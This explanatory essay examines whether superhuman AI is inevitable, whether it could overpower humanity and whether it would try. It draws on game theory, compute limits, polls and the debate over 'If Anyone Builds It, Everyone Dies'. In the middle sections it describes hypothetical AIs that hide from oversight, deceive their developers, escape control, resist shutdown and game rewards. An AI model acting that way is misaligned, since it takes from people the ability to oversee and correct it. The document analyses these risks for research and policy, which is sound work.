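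Maas does not expect restraint to be easy with AI. Restraint has been easier in the past when a technology needed many years of work before it had a profitable use, when a single institution controlled it, or when the public disliked it. AI companies can sell their products at almost every stage of development, and several of them compete. None of the cases above clearly combines a quick, overwhelming advantage with commercial returns during development and several capable rivals. These cases show that people can refuse valuable technologies, but hardly test the narrower Mechanize thesis.

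### A game with two builders

A simple game shows what restraint depends on. Two rivals each decide whether to build superhuman AI or hold back. The table gives one side's payoffs, and the other side's are the same with the roles reversed.

| | Rival restrains | Rival builds |
|---|---|---|
| **You restrain** | 3 | 0 |
| **You build** | 4 or 2 | 1 |

Suppose two rivals each choose whether to build superhuman AI or hold back, and score the outcomes by how much they prefer them. If your rival holds back, you get 4 by building and 3 by holding back. If your rival builds, you get 1 by building and 0 by holding back. Building is better in either case, so both sides build and get 1 each, although both would prefer the 3 they would get if both held back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and it is roughly the situation described by Vinge and by Barnett and colleagues.

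Now suppose building alone is worth only 2, because the builder may also lose control of the AI. If your rival builds, you still do better by building. But if your rival holds back, you get 3 by holding back and only 2 by building. Mutual restraint is therefore stable, since neither side gains by breaking it. Mutual building is also stable, so the result depends on how much each side trusts the other to hold back. If your rival holds back with probability q, holding back is worth 3q on average, while building is worth 2q + (1 − q), or 1 + q. Holding back is the better choice when q is above one half.

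The prisoner's dilemma turns into the more hopeful game only if the risk of losing control is substantial. Suppose a lone builder gets 4 by keeping control and 0 by losing it. A 50% risk of losing control brings the builder's average down to 2. Mutual restraint becomes stable once the risk passes 25%, because the average then falls below the 3 that each side gets when both hold back. Just above 25%, though, each side would have to be almost certain that the other was holding back.

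Grace works through a similar model, in which building costs 1 unit and a lone builder takes 10 from the other side unless the attempt destroys everything. She finds that if the chance of destruction is 50%, each side should do whatever the other does. Her payoffs imply that building is always better if that chance is below 45% and never better if it is above 90%. She stresses that the numbers are made up, and that human extinction would be far worse relative to the cost of research than her model assumes.

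In both models, players act on what they believe the risk to be, even if they are wrong. A government that wrongly thinks it can control superintelligence will behave as if it were in the prisoner's dilemma. Adding players also makes restraint harder. If a player has ten rivals, and each independently has a 90% chance of holding back, the chance that all of them do is only about 35%. That is too low for restraint to be the better choice in the second version of the game.

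The dispute therefore depends mainly on two questions that the history of the telephone and the wheel can't settle: whether the likely builders will come to see building alone as worse for them than all holding back, and whether each can check that the others are holding back.

### Limits on computing power

The physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, calls the inevitability of superintelligence "a choice masquerading as fate" and proposes a way for rivals to check on one another. Under his plan, no one could use more than 10²⁷ FLOP (single arithmetic operations) to train a model, or run one at more than 10²⁰ FLOP per second. When he wrote in March 2025, no system's training had reached the 10²⁷ limit. A chip cluster running at the speed limit would take about four months to perform that many operations.

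He chose computation because anyone can copy software, but very few companies can make advanced chips. One firm, ASML, makes the machines that etch them, and another, TSMC, manufactures the vast majority of the chips. Makers can also build controls into the chips. A chip could connect only to chips on an approved list, or stop working unless a regulator keeps renewing its licence. The regulator could also check where a chip is by timing its reply to a signal. Nothing travels faster than light, so a quick enough reply proves that the chip is nearby.

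Under the plan, the US government would first ask companies to stop training runs above the limit. Within about a year, it would require them to register any run above 10²⁵ FLOP. The United States, China and other countries that make advanced chips would then negotiate an agreement and set up an agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. Chips would send usage data directly to this agency, and countries that refused to join would face export controls.

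This would give each side in the game better grounds for trusting the other, and the narrow supply chain would leave fewer builders to worry about. It would do less to change what the builders want. Aguirre says at least the United States and China must each first decide, for their own reasons, not to build superintelligence. He concedes that the record of stopping major powers from developing a technology they strongly want "isn't great".

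The limits would weaken over time as well. Aguirre cites a finding that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance in image recognition has fallen 2.5-fold each year. If the same held for the most capable AI, a system that needs 10²⁷ FLOP now would need about 10²⁵ in five years, and the agency would have to lower its limit a hundredfold to keep up. As chips improved, the rules would also apply to smaller and smaller clusters, and eventually perhaps to single chips. Aguirre acknowledges these problems and presents the limits partly as a way to gain time. The limits could plausibly delay superintelligence by years, but they probably could not prevent it permanently.

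### Support for slowing down in late 2026

In 2022, Maas thought the public was less averse to AI than to some technologies that states had given up. Americans have since become much warier. In an AP-NORC poll from October 2026, 64% of US adults said AI was developing too fast, 27% said the pace was about right and 8% said it was too slow, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). About 8 in 10 thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, compared with slightly fewer than half for competing with China.

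Other polls had similar overall results. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reports that 63% said "too quickly" and 2% said "too slowly" in February. Results by party vary more. AP-NORC found that about three-quarters of Democrats but only about half of Republicans thought AI was moving too fast, while YouGov (2026) put Republicans at 66% a few months earlier. These questions were about pace, and someone who wants AI to develop more slowly may not want to give up superintelligence. Some worried people also feel powerless. A Minnesota truck driver told the AP that he could do nothing to control AI and that it was "going to evolve".

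AI companies are split over whether to slow down. Head Topics' *UN chief Guterres calls for global AI risk management framework* reports that in September 2026 the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceX called for a slowdown, while those of Nvidia and Meta wanted to press on. OpenAI's Sam Altman had told the *New York Times* in 2019 that "technology happens because it is possible", according to the newsletter Obsolete. The heads of leading laboratories may now doubt that building without limits would benefit them, and they may also simply want limits on their competitors. President Trump opposes a slowdown because he fears it would give China an advantage, and in September he obtained only a voluntary code of conduct from the companies.

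On 23 November, at a summit in Barbados, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for an international framework to manage AI risks, with independent oversight, as WAM's *UN chief urges global AI safety framework as risks outpace safeguards* (2026) reports. He wanted it within a year and suggested starting with shared safety measures, a testing regime and basic requirements for oversight. His proposal is far more modest than Aguirre's plan because it would not forbid anyone to build anything. At the same summit, French President Emmanuel Macron argued in a video message that companies should have to accept the principles of the Paris Call, a declaration on AI security, before they could sell in a market, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*. Such a rule would make building alone less profitable only if the countries that adopted it had markets too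 large for the builders to lose.

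## Whether a capable AI could overpower humanity

Suppose the calls for a slowdown fail and companies build advanced AI. Whether it could then overpower humanity is a question about its ability, separate from whether it would try. There are two main arguments that it could. In his book *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom argues that a machine far more intelligent than any person could do it. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, argued in 2022 that machines of human ability could do it if there were enough of them.

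### Winning by superior intelligence

In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* on Cold Takes, Karnofsky summarizes Bostrom's idea of a machine with "cognitive superpowers". The machine could design better AI, break into software around the world, manipulate people, make a fortune and invent weapons that existing armies could not withstand. It would also plan better than any human, so it would avoid any attempt to overpower humanity that people were likely to detect and stop.

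These abilities support one another. A machine that began with only a talent for AI research could use it to acquire the others, then spend the money it earned on equipment or human help. Its skill at planning is the most worrying, because governments often learn about a threat from failed attacks, and a machine that waited until it was nearly sure of winning would not give them that warning.

Bostrom also appealed to the gap between humans and other apes, using gorillas as the example. Notes from the Circus' *The Gorilla Is Not an Argument* (2026) objects that this comparison depicts helplessness without explaining which abilities would give a machine power over people who resist it. That is a fair criticism of the comparison, but Bostrom's list of superpowers does explain this. It includes hacking, persuasion and weapons research, which are all ways to gain power by thinking.

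It is unclear how much extra intelligence would improve an AI's hacking, persuasion and forecasting. Software contains many flaws, and a more intelligent AI would find more of them. Persuasion may be more limited, since some people will not betray their employer or start a war however good the argument. Forecasting certainly has limits. Nobody can predict the weather on a given day next year, because tiny measurement errors grow too quickly. A plan to defeat humanity would have to anticipate how millions of people react, and their reactions may be about as unpredictable as the weather.

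The definition of superintelligence obscures some of this difficulty because it covers strategy and persuasion as well as science, so anyone who grants that such a machine exists has nearly granted that it could win. Narayanan and his Princeton colleague Sayash Kapoor try to avoid this by splitting "intelligence" into capability and power, in a passage that Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes on his blog. A system can be extremely capable and still control very little, and they expect people and organisations to keep most control.

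### Winning by numbers

Karnofsky thinks AI could defeat humanity without superhuman abilities. He imagines a first human-level system that can do anything a person can do working remotely from a computer. Training it takes far more computation than running it, so whoever trained it already has enough hardware to run a great many copies.

He based his figures on the researcher Ajeya Cotra's "biological anchors" report, which estimates the computation such a system would need, partly by comparison with the human brain. Supposing that the system arrives around 2036, he assumed that training takes 10³⁰ operations and that one copy needs 10¹⁴ operations per second. The computation that went into training would then be enough for

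10³⁰ ÷ 10¹⁴ = 10¹⁶ seconds of work

A year has about 3.2 × 10⁷ seconds, so this is roughly 300 million years of work, and the developer could run 300 million copies for a year. That is more than 100 times the number of people in the US armed forces, including reserves, and about 6% of the world's working-age population. A full-time employee works about 2,000 of the 8,760 hours in a year, so the copies, which would not sleep, could work as many hours as 1.3 billion employees.

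The number of copies depends heavily on both the computation used for training and the computation needed to run each copy. Karnofsky's figure for running a copy is about a tenth of Cotra's central estimate, and with her figure the same training computation would support only 30 million copies. If a more efficient method could train the system with 10²⁷ operations, the limit in Aguirre's plan, that much computation would support only about 300,000 copies, even using Karnofsky's figure. Better algorithms might therefore bring advanced AI sooner but with fewer copies at first, unless they also reduced the computation needed to run each one.

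Karnofsky treats 300 million AI copies as a starting point. The copies could earn money to rent more hardware, and could research ways to run more copies on the hardware they had, so there might soon be billions. He asks readers to imagine a planet full of skilled people, as populous as ours and growing fast, trying to bring down civilization using only the internet. He thinks people would be right to worry about that planet, and should worry about a similar number of AIs for the same reason.

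OpenAI's Navier–Stokes solution gives some idea of what a large number of AIs can do together. Live Science reported in *"Why would you ruin your career?"* that about 10,000 AI agents found it in 88 hours, which adds up to about a century of non-stop work. Karnofsky's population of AIs would be 30,000 times as large. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work, which OpenAI denies having seen, so it is unclear how much the solution depended on a human idea.

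However, mathematics suits large groups of agents unusually well because they can test ideas and check the results entirely on a computer. Many steps in a struggle against humanity would go no faster with more agents, just as a hundred builders cannot make concrete set sooner. Copies of one system also tend to share its blind spots, so three hundred million of them would probably accomplish less than the same number of different people, and people might be able to use the same trick against every copy.

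### Bodies and off switches

Karnofsky argues that an AI without a body could still recruit human allies, pay people with money it had earned, and operate robots or military equipment remotely. The argument is convincing on this point. Many people already take instructions by email from an employer they have never met, and getting a warehouse built requires money more than physical strength.

He takes the off switch more seriously and admits that it would make winning harder for the AIs. In one situation he considers, people have put AI to work throughout the economy. The AIs could then behave well for years, as a population does before a revolution, until they had a real chance of winning together. They would first need somewhere to run that people could not shut down. Human allies might own the property for them, or the AIs might deceive a company about what its own computers were doing.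 Such a base could grow until governments hesitated to attack it, as they hesitate to attack many small countries today.

In the other situation, people deliberately run very few AIs. Karnofsky thinks this could be even more dangerous, because there would be spare computers everywhere and little competition for them. A single AI that got loose could copy itself onto more and more of them. He borrows the researcher Carl Shulman's description of such a world as "dry tinder everywhere, waiting for sparks". Keeping the number of AIs small would therefore help only if people also secured or limited the hardware.

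AI copies would be harder to hide as their number grew. A leading AI chip of the mid-2020s performs about 10¹⁵ operations per second and uses about a kilowatt, so it could run ten copies by Karnofsky's figures. Ten thousand copies would need a thousand chips and a megawatt of power, which is easy to overlook. Running all 300 million would be impossible to hide, because it would take 30 million chips and 30 gigawatts, the output of about thirty large nuclear reactors.

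Most of the copies would therefore run in data centres that people know about and could physically reach. It is less certain that people would shut them down in time. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, warn that a superintelligence might become so embedded in power grids, finance and communications that turning it off would cause widespread disruption. Leaders would have to accept that damage based on evidence that might be ambiguous, and the AI could be arguing against a shutdown.

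### Resources, factories and rivals

Even a brilliant plan takes materials, time and people to carry out. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) discusses medicine, where AI may well speed up drug discovery but clinical trials still take years. An AI developing weapons could avoid regulatory delays by ignoring the law, but it would still have to wait for prototypes, tests and factories.

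This objection is strongest against the idea that a machine could devise an overwhelming new weapon within days by thought alone, and weaker against a machine that uses what already exists. Swoboda and colleagues argue that a superintelligence could make money on financial markets, shape public opinion and break into industrial or military networks, none of which requires new physics. They may be too confident about the money, because trading profits shrink as trades get larger, and a fund that absorbed a noticeable part of the world's wealth would attract regulators.

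But conquerors have sometimes started with very little. Cortés landed in Mexico with a few hundred soldiers and defeated the Aztecs with the help of smallpox and tens of thousands of their local enemies, who had their own reasons for fighting. An AI might likewise gain power by helping one human faction against another, and its allies would not have to understand what the eventual result would be.

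A related objection is that AI cannot do without human industry. Blake Richards, Agüera y Arcas and two colleagues made this case in a 2023 essay that Swoboda and colleagues discuss. People supply the electricity, make the chips and build the data centres. Richards and his colleagues argued that a superintelligence would know this and try to preserve humanity, since we are "as fundamental to AI's existence as oxygen-producing plants ...". To survive without us, it would need a fully automated economy, which they thought was a long way off.

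Dependence gives an AI a good reason to keep people alive, but not to leave them in charge. Plantation owners depended on the people they enslaved and still controlled them. As with Butler's machines, the protection would also end once AI no longer needed human workers, and some companies, including Mechanize, are trying to make that happen. So the objection is strong for the next few years but gets weaker with each industry that people automate.

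Others expect rival AIs to keep one another in check. Prakash Narayanan, a podcast host (not the Princeton computer scientist), defended an extreme version of this view in a November 2026 debate with Shapira, *There’s ZERO Chance of AI Doom By 2050*. He expects AI to start improving itself within a year and thinks it may already be smarter than any single person. Yet he puts the chance of doom by 2050 at "literally zero", because AI is a "multiplayer game" and somebody has to pay for every data centre, so no single system can take over.

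Karnofsky accepts that this objection is reasonable against many stories about a single AI. He replies that if AIs in general have different goals from humans and are willing to cooperate against us, it makes no difference how many companies own them. The outcome then depends on how many AIs there are, and what resources they have, compared with humans. The reply is correct but assumes a lot about cooperation. Copies of one model might well act together, even if thousands of different firms rent them. But systems that different companies trained for different purposes have less reason to trust each other.

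Rivalry also protects people only if defence can keep up with attack. The record in computer security is fairly encouraging. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), Kapoor and Narayanan point out that for years automated tools have been far better than unaided people at finding software flaws, and that anyone can download them. Defenders gained more from these tools than attackers did, partly because they had better access to the systems they were testing. But Kapoor and Narayanan also recall that in the early days of the internet, teenagers could bring down major websites. Online shops can tolerate a few years in which defence lags behind, but that delay would be too long if an attacker could win permanently in the meantime.

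### Chances to intervene

Even if an AI could defeat humanity, people might stop it before it did. The psychologist Steven Pinker's advice about a malevolent, all-powerful and tamperproof computer was "don't build one". In 2016 Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, suggested that people would notice an AI trying to exterminate them and turn off the computers. He has since said that AI poses an existential risk, mainly through misuse.

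Swoboda and colleagues turn such remarks into a formal argument. A superintelligence could threaten humanity only after passing several checkpoints, and people can intervene at every one. They list five:

- people decide whether to build it;
- they decide whether to give up control of the resources it needs;
- they decide whether to automate the whole economy;
- they decide whether to give it access to weapons of mass destruction;
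- they can shut it down if it becomes a threat.

The conclusion is that humans can prevent the catastrophe by making appropriate decisions.

Swoboda and colleagues doubt that any checkpoint would work once a superintelligence exists. It could gain access to weapons by hacking, and could copy itself to many locations before anyone tried to shut it off. They think the decision whether to build one is a more promising checkpoint, but it requires people to recognize a dangerous system in advance and agree not to make it. AI models have developed abilities that their makers did not predict. When the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from technology, called for a six-month pause in 2023, no leading laboratory joined.

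People who expect human defeat dismiss the later checkpoints too quickly, because we may reach some of them before anyone builds a superintelligence. Armies are already deciding which weapons to connect to AI, and companies are deciding how much to automate, while AI is still worse than people at much of this work. Careful decisions now would leave a later superintelligence with fewer machines to take over. It might still overpower humanity, but it would have more to do and more chances to make a visible mistake.

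Several checkpoints offer less protection than their number suggests, because they aren't independent. Commercial pressure that leads people to build a system would also lead them to give it resources and automate around it, and an AI that could deceive its developers could probably deceive whoever guards the off switch. If each of five checkpoints had an independent 50% chance of stopping a dangerous AI, only about 3% of such AIs would get past them all, but if one cause is enough to defeat all five, the risk could be close to 50%.

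Karnofsky also expects some warning signs but doubts they would be enough. He notes that revolutions have warning signs too, yet people can start fighting very quickly once they see an opportunity to act together.

### How fast institutions let things change

Narayanan and Kapoor give a different reason for expecting people to stay in control. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) distinguishes three stages: inventing AI methods, developing products, and adoption by people and firms. Each stage has its own limits on how fast it can move. A hospital or bank that buys a new system must also reorganize its work, train its staff and satisfy regulators. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore expect AI to transform the economy over decades, as did electricity, which they also count as a "normal" technology.

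If they are right, people would have time to correct mistakes, and AI would not control many important systems soon. They expect human jobs to consist increasingly of controlling AI. They also reject the idea of a sudden jump to superintelligence, which they call "incoherent as usually conceptualized". But they describe only the foreseeable future and say they do not know what comes after it, so their view is compatible with AI becoming able to overpower humanity later.

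*AI is not normal technology*, a reply to the essay on the forum LessWrong, objects that the essay moves from the claim that AI's effects will arrive gradually to the claim that AI is continuous with past technologies. The objection seems right, because a technology can spread slowly and still be new in kind. AI can make plans, for example, which electricity could not. A later guide to the essay, published in its authors' newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, describes the thesis as a very weak claim about how technology affects society, which leaves room for many outcomes.

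Slow adoption is also poor protection against an attacker. In their May 2026 essay, Narayanan and Kapoor explain that their argument about misuse is separate from the one about jobs, because an attacker can cause harm without waiting for organisations to adopt AI. They were writing about human attackers, but a misaligned AI that had escaped control would not have to wait either. Narayanan nonetheless maintained in a 2026 Persuasion interview, *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn't All That Revolutionary*, that many bottlenecks stand between AI's capabilities and their effects, both good and bad.

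Their answer to attackers is resilience, which means making society better able to withstand and recover from harm. They want schools, hospitals and power grids to use AI to find their own weaknesses, and they want better checks on dangerous materials. They prefer this to restricting AI models, because they think rivals can match the best models within months. Resilience would help against an AI as well as a criminal. However, they admit that the US government has so far been bad at this kind of work.

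In November 2026 Kapoor, Narayanan and Rishi Bommasani founded a research organisation, STABL, to study these bottlenecks. Kapoor and colleagues expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, but think human and organisational change will set the pace. They criticise both AI executives and some of the industry's fiercest critics for treating superintelligence as all-powerful. Their position is still cautious, since it calls for dramatic institutional reform rather than assuming that existing institutions will be enough.

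### Why defeat is easier than extinction

In 2025 the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation known for its work on nuclear strategy, published a study of whether AI could kill everyone. Its lead author, Michael Vermeer, describes it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. His team of three tested the hypothesis that no one can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat. They expected it to hold because humans are adaptable, numerous and widely dispersed. They did not ask whether AI would try to kill everyone, and they did not count a catastrophe that left survivors as extinction.

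The team examined how AI might exploit three hazards:

| Hazard | What the team concluded |
|---|---|
| Nuclear war | Would be cataclysmic, but would most likely leave survivors, even if AI could launch every weapon |
| Disease | A plausible extinction threat, though isolated communities would be very hard to reach |
| Climate change | Not an extinction threat in its ordinary form; deliberate and far more extreme warming could be one, but only after a huge industrial effort that escaped international monitoring |

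A disease that killed 99.99% of humanity would still leave more than 800,000 people, and Vermeer thinks a few thousand could eventually revive the species. Largely for this reason, he concluded that extinction would be very hard for AI to bring about, "though not completely out of the realm of possibility". This falls well short of confirming the hypothesis, because two of the three hazards remained possible routes to extinction.

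The team concluded that an AI would need to do four things to cause human extinction: adopt it as an objective, gain control of the physical systems that create the threat, persuade people to help while hiding what it was doing, and keep operating after human society had collapsed. Vermeer thinks someone could plausibly build an AI capable of all four, perhaps by accident. He nevertheless opposes halting AI development, because people would lose large benefits to avoid a very uncertain danger. He recommends cutting nuclear arsenals, monitoring for pandemics and funding research on AI safety.

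Critics of the RAND study object that an advanced AI would not be limited to hazards people already know about. This is a real gap, since nobody in 1900 would have listed nuclear weapons, but no study could answer the objection. RAND can show that the known hazards are hard to make fatal to everyone, and that any unknown hazard would also have to reach the same scattered population.

The requirement that AI intend extinction is more doubtful. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) sorts the ways AI could lead to the death of all or almost all humans by who, if anyone, intends the killing. States, institutions, individuals or the AI itself might intend it, or people might die as a side effect of an economy that machines run for other purposes. The paper does not present any of these futures as inevitable. But if nobody has to intend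 the result, the lack of an AI that wants humans dead is not enough to rule it out.

Taking power is much easier than killing everyone. An AI that wanted to rule would not have to reach remote islands or outlast human society, and it could keep people at work in the power stations. It would need to control important systems and get enough human cooperation, which are only part of RAND's list. In May 1940 German bombers killed roughly a thousand people in Rotterdam, and the Dutch army surrendered the same day. The Netherlands had almost nine million people, but the Germans already had troops there and could threaten other cities, so they could win by killing only a tiny fraction of the population.

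Human defeat must also be irreversible, which is harder to achieve. The Netherlands was free again after five years because its allies kept fighting. An AI that had beaten only some countries would run the same risk that the others would liberate them. But if it had beaten every country, no allies would be left to free them, and it could take its time deciding what to do with the people it ruled. So evidence that humans are hard to exterminate is weak evidence that they are hard to defeat.

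### What present systems can do

Neither Bostrom's argument nor Karnofsky's is about the AI of December 2026. In October METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, reviewed Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low as of July. METR's best guess was that the claim was true, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. It gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and called the company's risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". METR also saw examples, omitted from the public version, that led it to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose.

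Safety that comes from incapacity shrinks as models improve. Anthropic released a more capable model, Claude Fable 5.2, about three weeks after the review.

In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, published in November, the research group Epoch AI gave six recent models tasks from its own staff's work and graded the results by hand. None met the standard Epoch expects of employees on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmarks. Two Claude models did match a contractor at analysing a data centre. In research, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble picking out the important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by humans.

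Kapoor and colleagues found something similar when they had leading AI agents carry out open-ended AI research. Expert reviewers clearly rejected the agents' papers. The researchers see a growing gap between tasks whose results are easy to verify, where AI has improved very fast, and tasks whose results are harder to verify.

Taking power from people who resist would be one of the harder tasks for an AI, because it could not rehearse the whole task or verify its plan in advance. A tendency to trust its first idea would therefore be a serious handicap. AI companies have a strong commercial reason to train this tendency out of their models, because it also makes the models less useful for ordinary work.

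## Whether a capable AI would try to take power

The ability to defeat humanity is not a motive for doing so. Most large countries could overrun a small neighbour, and few try. People who expect a capable AI to make the attempt usually reason in four steps:

1. An AI can be extremely intelligent and still have almost any goal.
2. Developers have only imperfect control over the goals an AI acquires in training.
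3. Almost any goal gives an AI reasons to gain resources and influence, and to stop people from shutting it down.
4. An AI with such reasons will act on them once it expects to win.

None of this requires consciousness or hatred. In this debate, an AI "wants" something if it reliably acts to bring it about and tries another way when blocked.

### From almost any goal to power

Bostrom called the first claim the orthogonality thesis in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). By intelligence he meant skill at finding means to an end, which can serve a cruel or pointless end as well as a good one. The philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon accept that this may be true, but think an AI would threaten humanity only if it had a richer kind of intelligence, which includes reflecting on its own goals. Such an AI, they argue, would seek ethical coherence and might drop a monstrous goal. Bales,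 D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini reply in *Artificial Intelligence* that people in history have threatened large parts of humanity without any such change of heart. It is also unclear why an AI would have to reflect on its goals to be dangerous, since hacking, persuasion and weapons design are all matters of finding means to ends.

The orthogonality thesis is only that great intelligence and bad goals *can* go together. Developers do not pick goals at random, so whether an AI ends up with bad goals depends largely on how well training works. In reinforcement learning, developers may reward the wrong thing. OpenAI trained an agent to play a boat-racing game by rewarding it for points, and it learned to circle through the same targets instead of finishing the race. Even if the reward is right, the system may learn a goal that matches it only during training. Bales and colleagues describe an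 agent that researchers trained to collect apples and avoid monsters. It learned to pick up shields for protection and kept collecting them where there were no monsters.

Badly chosen rewards also cause problems outside games. Hadshar (2023), in *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI*, describes a health-care system from 2019 that learned to predict what patients would cost. Black patients had less access to care, so less money was spent on them, and the system rated them as less sick than white patients even when they had more chronic illnesses. Hadshar found strong evidence that AI systems exploit badly chosen rewards, but only a few debatable examples of systems pursuing the wrong goals in new settings. An agent that hoards useless shields is more incompetent than dangerous, and none of the failures was catastrophic.

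Instrumental convergence is supposed to explain how a mistaken goal becomes a dangerous one. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro set out the idea in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), and Bostrom developed it. Suppose an AI wants only to prove theorems. Money would buy it computers and research assistants. It would prove no more theorems if people shut it down, and it would stop wanting to if they changed its goal. It therefore has reasons to collect money, keep running and preserve its goal. People could interfere with all of these, so it also has a reason to gain influence over them. An AI that wanted to cure cancer or sell shoes would have the same reasons.

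There are exceptions. An AI whose goal was to do nothing would have no use for money. The legal scholar Peter Salib doubts that AIs would generally want to improve themselves, because an AI might have the same problem as its makers and be unable to control what its improved successor wanted.

An AI with a reason to take power may also have stronger reasons not to. Most people could use more money but do not rob banks, partly because they might go to prison and partly because they think robbery is wrong. An AI that was sure to win would have no punishment to fear, but it might still have something like a conscience, if training had given it one, or it might already be getting most of what it wanted by cooperating. The step from having a reason to acting on it is therefore the weakest of the four steps, unless there is a separate reason to think that training will leave out whatever would hold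 the AI back.

### If anyone builds it

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares believe there is such a ground. Yudkowsky founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2000, under another name, to build superintelligence, and Soares is now its president. The thesis of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) is more qualified than its title. As *IABIED Book Review* quotes it, the thesis is that if any group builds a superintelligence "using anything remotely like current techniques", and with anything like the present understanding of AI, everyone on Earth will die.

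So the claim assumes that someone builds a superintelligence, not just AI that matches skilled people, using methods like today's and while people understand AI about as poorly as they do now. It applies regardless of who the builder is or what they intend. The inevitability is only conditional, because Yudkowsky and Soares think people could refuse to build the machine, and they call for a worldwide halt.

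They predict extinction, which goes further than human defeat. Buck Shlegeris, who works on keeping untrustworthy AI under control, says in *I enjoyed most of IABIED* that it is unclear whether a misaligned superintelligence would kill everyone while taking over. Their prediction could therefore be false even if AI defeated humanity.

Yudkowsky and Soares expect AI to have bad goals mainly because of an analogy with evolution. Natural selection favoured people who passed on their genes, and it gave them a taste for sweet food because sugar was a sign of nourishment. People later invented sucralose, which is sweet but not nourishing, and contraception. Given new options, they pursued what they liked, which was only loosely connected with what evolution had selected for. Yudkowsky and Soares expect the same of an AI trained to be helpful. While it is weak, its drives produce helpful behaviour.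 Once it is powerful enough to satisfy those drives in other ways, they think it will act in ways its developers never wanted, and people will be in its way.

The title of Robin Hanson's review, *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*, hints at an awkward consequence of Yudkowsky and Soares's argument. If a mind's origins tell us so little about what it will want in new circumstances, we should also worry about what our descendants will want after a few centuries of new technology. Yudkowsky and Soares could reply that our descendants will at least start with human brains. That seems right, but if so, the starting point matters, and developers have some influence over where an AI starts.

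### The reviewers and the replies

Reviewers who take the danger seriously have still criticized the book's certainty. In *More Was Possible*, a review for the magazine *Asterisk*, Clara Collier argues that the case depends on a very fast jump from weak AI to superintelligence, an assumption the book hardly defends. Yudkowsky and Soares say humanity gets only one try at making a superintelligence safe. Collier answers that if AI improves gradually, people will have many tries, because they can learn from each system before building the next. Collier also points out that the book blames AI's strange goals on companies "growing" AI through training instead of writing it by hand. Yet Yudkowsky reached the same conclusion in 2006, when he assumed that programmers would write it by hand.

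Yudkowsky replied that his argument does not need a fast jump, and Max Harms, who works at MIRI, defends this in *Contra Collier on IABIED*. In the book's takeover story, the AI cannot improve itself much until after it has won. Harms compares the problem to deflecting an asteroid, where everything engineers already know about spacecraft is relevant, but if they miss, nobody is left to try again. In a later exchange, Collier agreed that parts of the review had overstated the point about speed, but still held that the book's scenario makes sense only if the first AI with human breadth differs radically from the systems before it.

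Whether people will get one try or many is partly an empirical question. Harms is right that no one can learn from a takeover that succeeds. How much people can learn beforehand depends on how similar the last safe system is to the first dangerous one. Rob Bensinger, also of MIRI, argues in *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that they will differ in the most important way, because only the dangerous one could succeed in taking over. He imagines a ruler who feels safe from a coup because he gives his general only one new soldier a day. However slowly the army grows, tests of the general while it is too small to win are poor evidence of what he will do once it is large enough.

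The comparison is a good one, but it supports Bensinger's argument less than he thinks. Many countries have generals who could probably seize power, and most of those generals never try. Their governments chose them largely on their conduct as junior officers, when they could not have staged a coup. With humans, then, behaviour before gaining power evidently helps predict behaviour afterwards. It is unclear whether this also holds for AIs, whose minds people understand much less well.

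Shlegeris is sympathetic to the claim that a superintelligence built with today's methods, in a world like today's, would be fatal, but he finds a different gap in the argument. By the time anyone can build a superintelligence, powerful AI may have been at work for years, and researchers may have had long practice with systems that misbehave. To justify their book's title, Yudkowsky and Soares need to show that none of this would change the outcome, and Shlegeris says the book has almost nothing on the subject. Bensinger answers that weaker AIs would be little help. An AI that isn't capable enough to notice that its own preferences conflict with human ones probably can't solve the alignment problem either, and one that does notice can't be trusted to help. This is plausible if solving the problem takes one deep insight, but less so if the work divides into many smaller jobs whose results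 people can check.

The philosopher William MacAskill accepts that an AI takeover is a serious risk but thinks the book conflates imperfect and catastrophic misalignment. An AI with somewhat wrong goals might still dislike risk and so not stake everything on a coup. He also considers evolution a poor guide to how hard alignment is, because engineers can test a model in a wide variety of situations and evolution could not. Bensinger replies that dislike of risk protects people only while seizing power is the risky choice. A cautious AI might feel safer in charge, since humans left to themselves could build a rival. He also thinks the tests will miss whatever appears only when an AI has options that nobody anticipated.

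MacAskill replies that present safety work may well be insufficient, but he questions how anyone can be nearly certain that *all* the work people do before superintelligence, including work done with the help of advanced AI, will be insufficient too. Harms has since moved towards MacAskill on one point. In *Max Harms's Shortform*, he calls the distinction between kinds of misalignment "vital" and says he was probably wrong about corrigibility, the disposition to let people correct or switch off an AI. A system can apparently have this disposition imperfectly and still not grab power at every chance.

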